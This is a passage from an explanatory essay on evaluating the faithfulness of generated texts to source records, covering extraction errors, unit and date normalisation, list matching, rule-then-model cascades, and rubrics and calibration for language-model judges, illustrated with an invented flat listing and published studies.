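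The recommendation scores probably depend mostly on whether the model returns "N/A" correctly. Three measures of text similarity gave GPT-4o almost the same score for recommendations, between 0.885 and 0.888, but their scores for location ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. This would happen if most reports had no recommendation and the answers were either exactly right or completely wrong. Llama often filled the field with phrases that recommended nothing, such as "signs of generalized fluid overload", even though its prompt told it to return "N/A" in such cases. Offering the option therefore isn't always enough with a small model.

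All the models in this test date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent example of extraction into a fixed form. Its schema describes people by 1,290 characteristics. A language model filled it in from sources such as Wikipedia biographies and Amazon reviews, and left a field empty if the source did not support a value. Six people rated 100 of the extracted records, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5. That is encouraging for such a large schema, but one can't tell from an average rating how many fields were wrong.

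### One call or one call per field

CLEAR uses a single call for all 13 presence labels and separate calls for the other attributes, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the separate calls helped. The other evidence on whether to split the calls is indirect. Ferguson and colleagues found that the rate of valid output fell sharply on their 369-field schema for company filings. In the Box study, F1 was around 0.8 for a handful of fields from the public contracts and between 0.36 and 0.48 for the leases with more than 40 fields, though the leases were different documents and may have been harder.

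Kartáč and colleagues directly measured the effect of combining tasks, but for judging instead of extraction. Their models had to decide whether a source supported each claim and how much harm a mistake could do. When one call handled both tasks, the correlation with experts' judgements of support fell from 0.79 to 0.77 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and from 0.73 to 0.72 for the open model Gemma 4 31B. The difference was statistically significant but small.

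Using a separate call for each field leaves more room for instructions and examples, and a formatting error in one call does not affect the others. Separate calls also use more tokens, since the model processes the text again for every field, and each call lacks the context of the other fields. If a listing mentions a deposit of €2,900 and the prompt covers only the agency's fee, the model may return €2,900 because it is the only one-off payment in the text. If the prompt includes both fields, the model can record the amount as the deposit.

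A single call is the sensible default for a form with eleven fields, such as the one for the flat. For larger schemas, each call can extract a group of related fields, such as all the payments or everything about the building. Separate calls are worth trying for the few fields that prove unreliable in testing.

### Why the extractor should not see the record

Showing the extractor the recorded values would make its task easier, because checking a value is easier than finding one. "Does the listing give the rent as €1,450?" is a simpler question than "What rent does the listing give?" Han and Jalagam found evidence for this when they gave a second model, the grader, the same contract text and instructions as their extractor, plus the values the extractor had returned. The grader scored each value and replaced those it considered wrong. Its values matched the experts' answers in 80.5 per cent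 of cases, compared with 73.3 per cent for the extractor. The gap was wider on hard cases, at 76.6 against 61.1 per cent.

They conclude that checking a candidate may be easier than searching from scratch. They did not test a grader that worked without the candidates, so some of the gain could also come from having a second reading of any kind.

In the same figures, the grader agreed with the extractor on 86.3 per cent of values, but only 73.3 per cent of the extractor's values were right. The grader therefore accepted wrong answers for at least 13 per cent of all values, about half of the 26.7 per cent that the extractor got wrong. This may be due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen. The passages may also have been difficult for both models, or some of the experts' answers may have been wrong, as Han and Jalagam found in other checks of the same collection.

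Anchoring would do more harm if the candidates came from the source record. A grader that accepts an extractor's wrong guesses can make errors in any direction. But the recorded value is what a faithful text would contain, so a model that leans towards it will report agreement that isn't there, which nearly always raises the text's score. If the record gives a rent of €1,450 and the listing gives €1,540, a reader who expects the first number can easily overlook the swapped digits. If the listing has no availability date but the prompt shows 1 February, the model may fill in the date and hide the omission.

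A second model can review the first model's completed form against the text, with the quotations beside the values. This avoids the risk as long as neither model is given the record. The schema must not contain values from the record either. If the description of the rent field includes "for example, 1,450" and someone copied that number from the record, the extractor has in effect been given the answer.

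CLEAR has a milder version of the problem. Each attribute prompt states that an earlier reading marked the condition as positive. If that reading was wrong, the model has to choose "N/A" to avoid inventing, for example, a severity for an effusion that doesn't exist. Existing answers can anchor people too. The radiologists who made CLEAR-Bench labelled presence from scratch, but for the other attributes they corrected the models' answers. The ratings of GPT-4o may therefore be somewhat generous, because a borderline answer is easy to accept when it is already on the screen.

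### How extraction goes wrong

Seven kinds of error deserve a test case each before anyone relies on the extractor. These examples are invented:

| Failure | In the text | Extracted value |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a field the text never mentions | no availability date | available from: immediately |
| Lost negation | "No pneumothorax." | pneumothorax: positive |
| Hardened hedge | "Pets may be possible." | pets: welcome |
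| Wrong referent | "The flat comes with a garage. It was rebuilt in 2021." | flat rebuilt: 2021 |
| Value attached to the wrong entity | "Severely enlarged heart, small effusion." | severity of effusion: severe |
| Only one of several values kept | "Gas heating and a wood stove." | heating: gas |
| Silent correction | "A flat of 68 square feet." | floor area: 68 square metres |

Silent correction is the hardest extraction error to notice, because the extracted value looks right. Suppose a listing describes a flat of 68 square feet, which is implausibly small, and the record says 68 square metres. A language model tends to produce the likelier phrase, so it may extract "68 square metres". The comparator then reports a match and misses a serious error in the listing. The rule that units must occur in the quotation would catch this error, since "metres" is not in the sentence. It would not catch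 a corrected name or a corrected "yes". The best protection against those is a test set with deliberate mistakes in the texts.

Extraction can lose a hedge even when the model makes no mistake. When the radiologists labelled reports for CLEAR-Bench, they distinguished "confidently present" from "likely present". Jiang and colleagues then merged the two into "positive", so "Likely reflecting compressive atelectasis" gets the same label as a plain statement that the condition is present. This keeps the labels simple and comparable with earlier work, but a generated report can present a suspected condition as definite without lowering its score for presence.

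Kartáč and colleagues examined how a model had split veterinary answers into separate claims and found that some claims changed the answer's meaning or were unclear without it. One answer linked a higher risk of early death to the combination of old age and a brain lesion, but the model also extracted a claim that each alone raised the risk. Another answer described the evidence for giving horses low-dose ketamine for abdominal pain as limited, and from this the model extracted the claim that ketamine is used for that purpose. Two claims referred to "this scenario" and "the same cohort", which a reader could not identify without the original text.

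When a report describes a condition as mild in one place and severe in another, CLEAR lets the model answer "mixed". The model then doesn't have to pick one severity, but the form doesn't record which place had which. Lost negation is easier to screen for. A program can flag any positive value whose quotation contains "no", "not" or "without" for a second check, though this will raise some false alarms.

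### Measured error rates

Hand checks of extraction in other settings give very different figures. The best comes from Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash split models' answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains into short claims. Two of the researchers then compared 410 claims with the 15 answers they came from and found 409 faithful to the answer. Thirteen of the claims were accurate but hard to understand on their own, and the extraction left out three claims.

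For VetScore, Kartáč and colleagues checked 120 passages that Gemini 3 Flash had split in the same way, and found issues in 11, or 9 per cent. Five had a slight change of meaning, three needed further splitting, two had unresolved references and one yielded uninformative claims. They found no invented or missing claims. Correcting the 11 passages by hand changed their faithfulness scores by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

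The two extractors were about equally good, although one check found problems in 9 per cent of passages and the other found one unfaithful claim in 410. The first check counted passages, and the second counted claims. A passage in the VetScore data contains about four claims, so the 120 passages held roughly 500. If each of the 11 problem passages had a single bad claim, about 2 per cent of the claims were faulty. Kartáč and colleagues also counted claims that depend on missing context. By that standard, Bouchard and colleagues had 14 problem claims out of 410, or 3.4 per cent.

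González and Díaz (2026) report the lowest figure, 85 per cent, in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, which describes a tool for finding contradictions between documents. They selected 40 facts from five documents of 2,000 to 2,800 words each and checked whether Mistral Small 4 had extracted them. It had extracted 34, including all 17 from geography and biology but only five of the nine from history. One of the history facts it missed was that Edmund Burke wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France*.

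This measures completeness, so it should be compared with the three missing claims in the first check, not the 409 faithful ones. The task also differed, because the model had no list of fields to fill in and had to select which facts to extract from a long document. To save time, González and Díaz limited the number of facts per section and per document, which may have excluded some of the six. With only 40 facts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 93 per cent.

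A property listing is short, and its schema lists every fact to look for, which removes the main difficulties of that last task. For fields that the extractor can copy, such as the rent or the floor, error rates of a few per cent or less seem realistic with a current model. Fields where it must choose a category are closer to the severity ratings in CLEAR, and the figures for copied claims are a poor guide to them. Anyone setting up such a check should therefore mark up a few dozen texts by hand and count wrong, invented and missed values separately for each field.

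## Comparing hard fields: numbers, dates, names and categories

Recorded and extracted values are often written differently even when they agree. The comparator therefore first normalises both to a common form, such as a plain number with a unit or a date in year-month-day order. It then applies a rule to determine whether any remaining difference matters. Both steps involve choices, even for a definite field such as price.

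### Numbers and units

Some values differ only in formatting. The scorer that Zhang and colleagues use has no rule for thousands separators, so the text "1,000" does not equal the number 1000. *FAITH* (2025), a framework for finding hallucinations in text about financial tables, avoids this by converting "1.23 billion" to a base number before comparing it. It also treats "$", "USD" and "dollars" as the same unit. *ChartAgent* (2025), a system that answers questions about charts, converts "seven" to 7.

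Unit conversion should happen exactly once. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a project in which a model reads values off published graphs and a program converts them. One graph showed the square of the quantity the project needed. When the model and the program shared the conversion, both could take the square root, or neither, and either mistake shifted a correct reading by about eight powers of ten. Having the model return the values as plotted and leaving the conversion to the program reduced the error to about 10 per cent. The extractor prompt for the flat listing forbids conversion for the same reason.

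A program can also quickly check whether two converted values measure the same kind of quantity and whether they differ by a factor of ten or more, as in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026). A listing with 68 square feet instead of 68 square metres would narrowly fail the second check, because the areas differ by a factor of 10.8. A rent of €1,540 instead of €1,450 would easily pass, so the comparator also needs a tighter rule.

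A common margin of error for matching numbers is 5 per cent. *ChartAgent* lists several chart benchmarks that use it. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies it to recomputed research results and labels errors between 5 and 10 per cent "close". Such a margin makes sense when someone has estimated a value from a chart or repeated a long calculation. A model writing from a record is given the exact value, so only rounding can justify a difference. The rule in *FAITH* suits this case better: two numbers match if they are equal after rounding to the coarser of their two precisions.

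The flat shows how much the rule matters. The last column adds an invented mistake in the rent:

| Rule | "about 730 sq ft" for 68 m² | "about 70 m²" for 68 m² | €1,490 for €1,450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 per cent | no match | no match | no match |
| Within 2 per cent | match | no match | no match |
| Within 5 per cent | match | match | match |
| Equal after rounding | match | match | no match |

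Only the rounding rule accepts both floor areas and rejects the wrong rent. To apply it, the program should convert the recorded value into the unit used in the text, because the writer rounded in that unit. Here 68 square metres become 731.9 square feet, which round to 730. The rule is ambiguous for numbers that end in zero, since "70" may be exact or rounded to the nearest ten. In this listing the word "about" shows that the number is rounded, and for prices the schema can require the exact amount.

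Scoring the same texts at several tolerances is useful because it shows how much the results depend on the setting. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports such a check, in which small changes to a 5 per cent tolerance hardly affected the results. In *ChartAgent*, accuracy kept rising when the tolerance widened to 10 and 15 per cent.

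A percentage difference is undefined when the recorded value is zero, as with a flat that has no agency fee. The environmental study accepts anything up to 0.05 in that case, while *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* requires exactly zero unless rounding explains the difference. The latter also has the model extract the relation attached to a number, such as "equal to" or "less than". If a listing offers a flat for "under €1,500" and the recorded rent is €1,450, partial match seems the right verdict, because the listing is consistent with the record but less informative.

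### Dates, derived amounts and the flat's eight fields

Zhang and colleagues recognise eight common date formats, including "March 28, 2019" and "3/28/2019", and rewrite them all in year-month-day order. A date such as 1/2/2027 is still ambiguous, because it means 1 February in Britain and 2 January in the United States, so the schema has to specify the order of day and month. The comparator can check a relative date, such as "from next month" in a listing for a flat, only if it has the date the listing was written.

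A derived amount such as "two months' rent" has to be calculated, and the choice of inputs can be disputed. If a listing wrongly gave the rent as €1,540 instead of the recorded €1,450, a reader would expect a deposit of €3,080 instead of €2,900. A comparator that also used the listing's rent would report two contradictions for one mistake. If it used the recorded rent, it would report only the error in the rent field, where someone can correct it.

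With these rules, the flat's eight hard fields come out as follows:

| Field | Comparison | Field verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | "two-bedroom" becomes 2, which equals 2 | match |
| Floor area | 68 m² become 731.9 sq ft, rounded to 730 | match |
| Rent | 1,450 equals 1,450, both in euros a month | match |
| Floor | "third" becomes 3, which equals 3 | match |
| Deposit | 2 × €1,450 equals €2,900 | match |
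| Lift | "yes" differs from "no" | contradiction |
| Available from | 1 February, but no date in the text | omission |
| Energy rating | D, but no rating in the text | omission |

Even the floor number depends on convention, since Americans usually call the ground floor the first floor. For the lift, the comparator has to treat "no" as a value, not as a missing answer. In *Breaking the Autoregressive Chain*, Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026) had a model grade attributes extracted from Amazon product pages, using a prompt that treats "no" and "none" like an empty answer if the page doesn't settle the matter. That is reasonable for a television whose description never mentions a stand, but for the flat it would count the listing's false claim about the lift as an unsupported addition instead of a contradiction.

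### Numbers without their fields

Some checks ignore the fields and only test whether the right numbers appear in the text. *StructText* (Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write short reports from table rows, some from company filings and others from tables based on Wikidata. It then used a parser and search patterns to extract all the numbers from each row and its report, and compared the two sets with a tolerance of 0.1 per cent. Normalisation matters because a table may contain 2.65595E+11 where the report has $265,595,000,000.

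A language model extracted date and time expressions because their wording varies widely. SUTime, a rule-based tool, was a fallback for converting them to a standard form, so that "the fourth quarter of 2022" could match "2022 Q4".

In the reports on company filings, precision for numbers was 94 per cent and recall was 92 per cent. Precision is the share of numbers in the report that also occur in the row, and recall is the share of the row's numbers that occur in the report. For times, recall was 98 per cent but precision was only 82 per cent. At least some of the times counted as errors were correct. One report correctly gave the fiscal year as 2024, but the program counted it as wrong because no column contained that value explicitly.

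Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not cover what a number means in the text. A report that swapped revenue and net income could get a perfect score. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) has the same limitation. It searches the original paper for each extracted value and removes the value if no accepted form of it occurs. For a solar cell efficiency of 21.3 per cent, the accepted forms are "21.30", "21%" and "0.213". This search is useful for catching invented numbers, but it would pass a listing that swapped the rent and the deposit, giving the rent as €2,900 and the deposit as €1,450. Only a field-by-field comparison would find the two contradictions.

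### Names, categories and levels of detail

Names and codes need some exceptions to exact matching. For some fields on scanned forms, Zhang and colleagues ignore capitalization or a final full stop, or compare only the last ten digits of a phone number. They declare each exception in the answer key before scoring and apply it only if the exact comparison fails. Declaring exceptions in advance makes it harder to loosen a rule later because a favoured system did badly.

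Two values can also agree but differ in detail. Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026), in *From archive to resource*, extracted details such as diet and route of dosing from old animal studies at Bayer and Roche. A model compared each extracted value with an expert's. It labelled "Oral" partially correct if the expert had "Oral Gavage" (dosing through a tube into the stomach). The researchers counted partially correct values as true positives, so their precision and recall can't show how often the extraction lost detail.

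A rule can handle many of these cases if the schema arranges the allowed values in a tree, with "oral gavage" below "oral" and "intravenous" on another branch. The rule labels a term broader than the record's as a partial match and a term from another branch as a contradiction.

It also matters whether the text is more or less specific than the record. If the record has only "oral" and the text has "oral gavage", calling this a partial match would be misleading, because the added detail may be invented. Similarly, for dates, "available in February" omits the day from a record of 1 February, while "1 February" adds a day to a record that has only the month.

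### Lists

Some fields have several values in no particular order. *Bundesrecht* (2026), a resource for parsing references to German statutes, scores such fields in two ways. The strict method requires the extracted set to be identical to the annotated one, while the other counts each value separately. If a flat has gas heating and a wood stove but the listing mentions only the gas heating, the whole field is wrong under the strict method, while one of two values is correct under the other.

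For other lists, order matters. *LitXBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting materials experiments from papers, compares processing steps by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, rankings must be in the right order, but tied items may appear in any order.

Lists are hardest to compare when each item has several fields, because the comparator has to match the items before it can compare their values. Suppose a patient's record lists ramipril 5 mg once daily, then metformin 500 mg twice daily, and the generated note lists metformin 850 mg twice daily, then ramipril 5 mg once daily. If the comparator matches items by position, it compares ramipril with metformin and finds six contradictions, in the name, dose and frequency of both drugs, when only the metformin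 dose is wrong.

The usual solution is to calculate the mismatch for every possible pair and then choose the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently for long lists. Zhang and colleagues define the mismatch as the number of fields that differ, so the correct pairing of the two drugs has a total mismatch of 1 and the wrong one has a total of 6. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of experiments with a metal-coating process, uses relative error for numbers and string similarity for text. Ferguson and colleagues use a language model to choose the pairing.

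Some programs reject a pair that is too dissimilar. *Chronos* (2026), a system that extracts records from historical documents, requires a text similarity of at least 0.8. Glucophage is a brand of metformin, but "metformin 500 mg twice daily" and "Glucophage 500 mg twice daily" have a similarity of about 0.69, so a comparator with this threshold would not pair them. It would report one omitted drug and one added drug even though the note is correct.

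Counting by field makes the problem worse. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* counts every filled field of an unpaired item, as an omission on one side and as an unsupported value on the other. The brand name would produce three omissions and three unsupported values. Failing to pair items also inflates the count for real mistakes. A wrong drug name is one contradiction if the items are paired, but an omission plus an unsupported value if they aren't.

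Having no threshold causes the opposite problem. If a note leaves out ramipril and invents a prescription for aspirin, a method that pairs whatever is left will compare the two drugs and report contradictions instead of the actual errors, an omission and an addition.

It helps to align items only on the fields that identify them. *STAR-OPD* (2026), a method for extracting opinions from reviews, pairs opinions by target, aspect and sentiment, and only then scores their wording. For medicines, the identifying field would be the active ingredient, with a table that maps brand names to it. A medicine with the wrong dose would then still be paired with its source entry, and the error would count as a single contradiction.

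### Rules first, then a model

No set of rules covers every wording. A common compromise is a cascade, in which rules settle what they can and a language model sees only the rest. (*RadMatch* (2026), a method for radiology reports, likewise grades differences partly by rule and partly with a model.)

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why it works to apply rules first and then a model. The study tested three rule-based checkers on answers to mathematical problems. When the rules accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99 per cent of the time. But they rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, because such rules can miss equivalents such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". When only the rejected answers were sent to a model, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about three percentage points and precision stayed above 98 per cent. Using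 a small model for every answer could do worse than this combination, because its reasoning sometimes led it to reject an easy match.

For a property listing, rules can also settle many contradictions. If both rents are plain amounts in euros a month and they differ, the program can mark a contradiction without calling a model. The model should receive the values that the program could not parse or find in an alias table, along with the field's description. The prompt should also define what counts as complete, because in examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model gave credit for partly correct sets that the rules had rejected. It is also useful to log the values sent to the model, since recurring wordings can then be added to the alias table.

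### A cascade on 23,103 bibliographic fields

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, used a cascade to check citations. The BibTeX format already divides a citation into fields such as author, title and year. No model has to extract them from prose, so the study isolates the comparison stage.

In one study, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, generated BibTeX entries for 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The papers ranged from famous to almost uncited. Each prompt gave the title and the first author, or both authors if there were two. This produced 2,793 entries with nine fields each, which left 23,103 field values after excluding fields that did not apply.

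Each field got one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of the 23,103 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | matches any recorded version of the paper | 83.6% |
| Missing | recorded, but absent from the entry | 10.1% |
| Partially correct | overlaps with the recorded value | 3.5% |
| Fabricated | has no identifiable source | 1.8% |
| Substituted | belongs to a different paper or version | 1.0% |
| Not applicable | no recorded value | excluded |

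Only 50.9 per cent of the entries were correct in every field.

Years had to match exactly. The program converted titles to lowercase and removed their formatting commands. It also removed web prefixes from DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers. For venues, it used a table of 141 names for 40 journals and conferences. Only 99 venue values failed the lookup, and 94 of them were wrong, such as "JCO Oncology Practice" for the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. The table therefore covered nearly all the variation in venue names.

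The rules settled 93.6 per cent of the values, but they could assign only two labels, correct and missing. The other 1,472 values, including all those detected as wrong, went to a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It judged whether each value overlapped meaningfully with a recorded one and whether it clearly came from a different paper. Values that overlapped counted as partially correct. The rest counted as substituted if they clearly came from a different paper, and as fabricated otherwise.

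To check the model's labels, a person labelled 521 of the 3,476 values that reached the model in this experiment and two follow-ups. The person and the model agreed on 80.4 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.67. The person confirmed 95 per cent of the model's "partially correct" labels, 70 per cent of its "substituted" labels and 62 per cent of its "fabricated" labels.

Two fields, entry type and DOI, accounted for 66 of the 102 disagreements. When an entry's type was "misc" instead of "article", the model labelled it a fabrication and the person labelled it partially correct. The model also often treated a preprint's DOI as belonging to a different paper, while the person recognised the preprint as an earlier version of the same paper. Without these two fields, kappa rises to 0.84. Rao and Callison-Burch could have covered both conventions in the rules, for instance with a list of related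 entry types and a fuller list of preprints.

Separating fabricated values from substituted ones helps to find the cause of an error. A substituted value suggests that the writing model used the wrong source, which in a letting agency could be the row for the flat next door. In one follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude could also look papers up in a bibliographic database. This corrected about half of the missing and partially correct values, but only 18 per cent of the fabricated and 15 per cent of the substituted ones, because a search for the wrong paper returns the wrong record.

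It is hard to tell substituted values from fabricated ones by looking at one field at a time. In one entry, GPT-5 returned a different paper by the same first author. The judge labelled the title, journal and DOI as substituted but the volume, issue and pages as fabricated, although all of them matched the other paper. A number such as "23" doesn't show which journal it came from. The true share of substituted values is therefore probably higher than 1 per cent.

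The score for a hard field such as author depends on the matching rule. The main evaluation compared only the first author's surname and counted 90.7 per cent of entries as correct. When all surnames had to match, the figure fell to 79.6 per cent. Also requiring the right order made almost no difference.

Of the 310 entries that failed only the stricter rule, 33 per cent had a shortened author list, 17 per cent had extra names and 23 per cent had mostly different names. The remaining 27 per cent had the correct names in another format, such as "Séaghdha, Diarmuid Ó" for "Ó Séaghdha". With better handling of names, the figure under the stricter rule would have been about 83 per cent. The first surname may be enough to identify a paper, but a printed reference list needs all the authors' surnames.

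The choice of matching rule also affects comparisons between fields. Authors scored 91 per cent and titles 81 per cent, but the author rule covered only the first author listed, while a small difference in wording was enough for a title to fail. Under the stricter author rule, the two fields score about the same.

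## Judging soft fields: severity, importance and description

The rules for hard fields cannot judge two entries of the invented flat, because no conversion or alias table can determine whether "full of character" agrees with "dated, needs redecorating", or whether "lively" agrees with "busy, noisy by day".

Soft fields are hard to judge partly because many use graded words without fixed boundaries. One radiologist may call an effusion "moderate" where another would call it "small", which helps to explain why severity was among the weaker attributes in CLEAR. A description can also be literally true and still mislead. It may be true that a flat with 1970s wallpaper has character, but few readers who see that phrase next to "charming" will realise that the wallpaper needs to be removed. A faithful text can also imply a fact without stating it, as when a listing recommends earplugs but doesn't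 mention noise.

In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) call the range from fixed to open-ended fields an ambiguity spectrum. They had 22 open-weight models extract six fields from 888 papers about automating literature reviews. The best models got the publication year right 97 per cent of the time. For fields with several possible labels, they used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of labels in both the model's answer and the answer key divided by the number in either. The best overlap was 0.70 for a paper's subject area, 0.61 for the stage of a review that it automates and 0.37 for its computational approach. They did not measure how well independent annotators agree on each field, so it is unclear how much of the low score for approach is due to model error.

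Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, measured human agreement field by field. Croissant is a standard form with 30 fields for describing machine-learning datasets. A language model filled it in for 102 papers, and at least three people rated each value. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.96 on whether a dataset receives live updates and 0.45 on how its makers analysed their annotations. For the publisher, a seemingly hard field, it was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. Some annotators took "publisher" to mean the site that hosts the data, others the venue of the paper or the authors' institution. One more sentence in the schema could fix that, but it would help less with the analysis field, where annotators have to interpret passages from several parts of a paper.

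### Two readings of the flat

Suppose a letting agent and a prospective tenant both compare the listing with the record:

| Field | Agent's verdict | Tenant's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: "charming, full of character" for "dated, needs redecorating" | partial match, because agents often use the phrase for old interiors | contradiction, because "charming" promises a flat that is pleasant as it stands |
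| Street: "lively" for "busy, noisy by day" | match, because people expect noise on a lively street | partial match, because the noise is missing |

Someone else might call the condition an omission because neither phrase describes the state of the walls. All of these verdicts are reasonable.

The two raters may agree on more than the table suggests. Both would probably accept that the listing hints at an older interior and doesn't mention redecorating, but they differ on how much that omission matters. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when 21 models compared pairs of answers to the same question. Each model chose the better answer overall and decided which one had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or specificity. On 11,524 pairs on which the models had disagreed, any two models chose the same winner 49.8 per cent of the time but agreed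 on individual attributes 84.3 per cent of the time. For seven people judging 21 such cases, the figures were 57.6 and 92.8 per cent.

Agreement on winners is low partly because Cao and colleagues picked these cases for their disagreement. The high agreement on attributes is more informative, but it was not uniform. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2 per cent of the time.

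For the flat, this suggests replacing the broad question about condition with two narrower ones, whether the listing conveys that the interior is old-fashioned and whether it conveys that the flat needs work. A written rule can then turn the answers into a verdict, for instance a partial match if only one point comes across and a contradiction if the listing implies the opposite of either. The agent and the tenant may still argue about the rule, but they only have to settle it once.

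### Ways to record a soft verdict

One option is a closed scale with a written definition for each step. For the condition of a flat, it might look like this:

1. needs repairs before anyone can move in
2. habitable, but needs redecorating
3. old-fashioned or worn, but needs no work
4. in good condition throughout
5. newly renovated

On a scale for condition, the record's "dated, needs redecorating" is a 2. The extractor assigns the listing a step on the same scale or returns "not stated". The comparator can then treat the same step as a match, a neighbouring step as a partial match and anything further away as a contradiction. Details that have no step of their own are lost, so a flat with brown tiles and one with stained carpets may get the same number. The extractor still has to classify "full of character" as a 3, a 4 or "not stated".

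Scales for errors work the same way. The prompt in *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) defines a significant error in a radiology report as one that distorts clinical decisions, and an insignificant error as a stylistic difference or harmless deviation. It uses "critical" only for reports that contradict themselves.

Written definitions don't guarantee agreement. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists applied the same risk definitions to generated chest X-ray reports and chose the same category for 55 per cent of them. Kappa was 0.30, or 0.45 when weighted to penalise near misses less. Reviewers can also give the same overall grade for different reasons. The radiologists in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) agreed moderately on a three-step score for each report, but only 20 per cent of the 369 corrections to AI-generated reports came from more than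 one reviewer.

A partial-match category is less demanding than a full scale. Arda and colleagues began with a true/false rating, found in a pilot with 18 annotators that it could not capture partly correct values, and added a middle level. But one label now covers half a list, a vague paraphrase and a correct statement with one distorted detail, and undecided raters can use it to avoid a decision. Storing a reason with each verdict helps. The annotators for CroissantMiner could choose reasons such as "incomplete", which accounted for 43 per cent of the faults they marked, and "hallucination", which accounted for 10 per cent.

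A language model can also use a written rubric to decide whether the two descriptions are equivalent. This keeps the original wording and needs no scale, but the verdict depends on the model and the rubric, so both need testing.

Finally, several raters can judge the same field, and the evaluator can keep all their verdicts, such as three partial matches and two contradictions. This preserves real disagreement, but it costs more and gives the reader no single answer. Running one model several times is a poor substitute. *RadMatch*, a scoring method for radiology reports, returned the same error count for 99.5 per cent of report pairs when run four times with the same model on two chest X-ray collections. This suggests that the method is stable, but it doesn't measure how far radiologists would disagree.

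### What the rubric should allow

Arda and colleagues used the model GLM-5 to grade the 20 free-text fields on a three-level scale. A value is correct if it captures the essential content of the reference, whatever the wording. It is partially correct if it stays on topic but misses the central claim, distorts a key fact or mixes in unrelated material. Otherwise it is not correct. Small omissions and extra accurate detail don't lower the grade.

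That leniency suits a test of whether a model has understood a paper, but not a faithfulness check. If a listing added "with original floorboards" to a faithful description of a dated flat, the judge might accept the floorboards as extra detail, although the record doesn't mention them. The rubric for a listing therefore needs a separate verdict for additions. It should also name the part of the value that matters most, which for this flat is probably the need to redecorate.

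The rubric must also cover inference. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on interpretations, which are supposed to go beyond the wording of the source. Five models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all of the interpretations, and three people rated each one in a sample of 60.

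In one excerpt the interviewer exclaims "oh my god, that's a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. The human raters gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2.00 for faithfulness, on the grounds that it introduced information "not explicitly stated". In another fragment a speaker says little more than "for math teacher", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this interpretation 5.00, and the human raters gave it 2.22. Han and colleagues conclude that the judge penalised reasonable inferences and rewarded sentences that merely stayed close to the topic.

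These are the most extreme cases from a small sample, and the judge is an old model. The human scores also averaged accuracy, nuance and coherence, so they don't measure quite the same thing as the judge's faithfulness score. Individual raters were not very consistent. Their reliability was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect, although the average of three raters reached 0.74 to 0.78.

Still, both habits would cause errors in a listing check. A literal judge would fail "Ideal for tenants who want to put their own stamp on it", although most readers would understand that the property needs redecorating. "Redecorated throughout to replace a dated interior" contradicts the record but shares two key words with it, so a judge that relies on shared words might pass it. The rubric could accept any inference that an ordinary tenant would draw from the sentence, and include one example of each case.

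### Checking and calibrating the judge

Arda and colleagues chose their judge by comparing six models' ratings of 60 values with human ratings. GLM-5 agreed most closely with the human ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. After they revised the rubric and corrected the answer key, its kappa on the same 60 values was only 0.71. An agreement figure therefore applies only to the version of the rubric and answer key used to measure it, and it needs to be measured again if either changes.

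They then tested GLM-5 on 200 further values, with extra difficult cases. Two of the researchers rated these independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched the final ratings in 71.5 per cent of cases, almost as often as the two raters matched each other (72.0 per cent). The gap in kappa was somewhat larger, with 0.66 for the judge and 0.74 for the two raters. The judge was more lenient in 45 of its 57 disagreements with the final ratings. Of the ten values checked in each field, it matched all ten for annotator demographics but only four for missing data.

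If a judge errs in a consistent direction, a labelled sample can correct the average. Zabaleta and Lin did this for two free-text fields, a paper's evaluation results and its limitations. They labelled 29,724 of their judge's decisions on 100 papers and used them to estimate its sensitivity (the share of true matches that it accepts) and its specificity (the share of non-matches that it rejects). The usual correction is:

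true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

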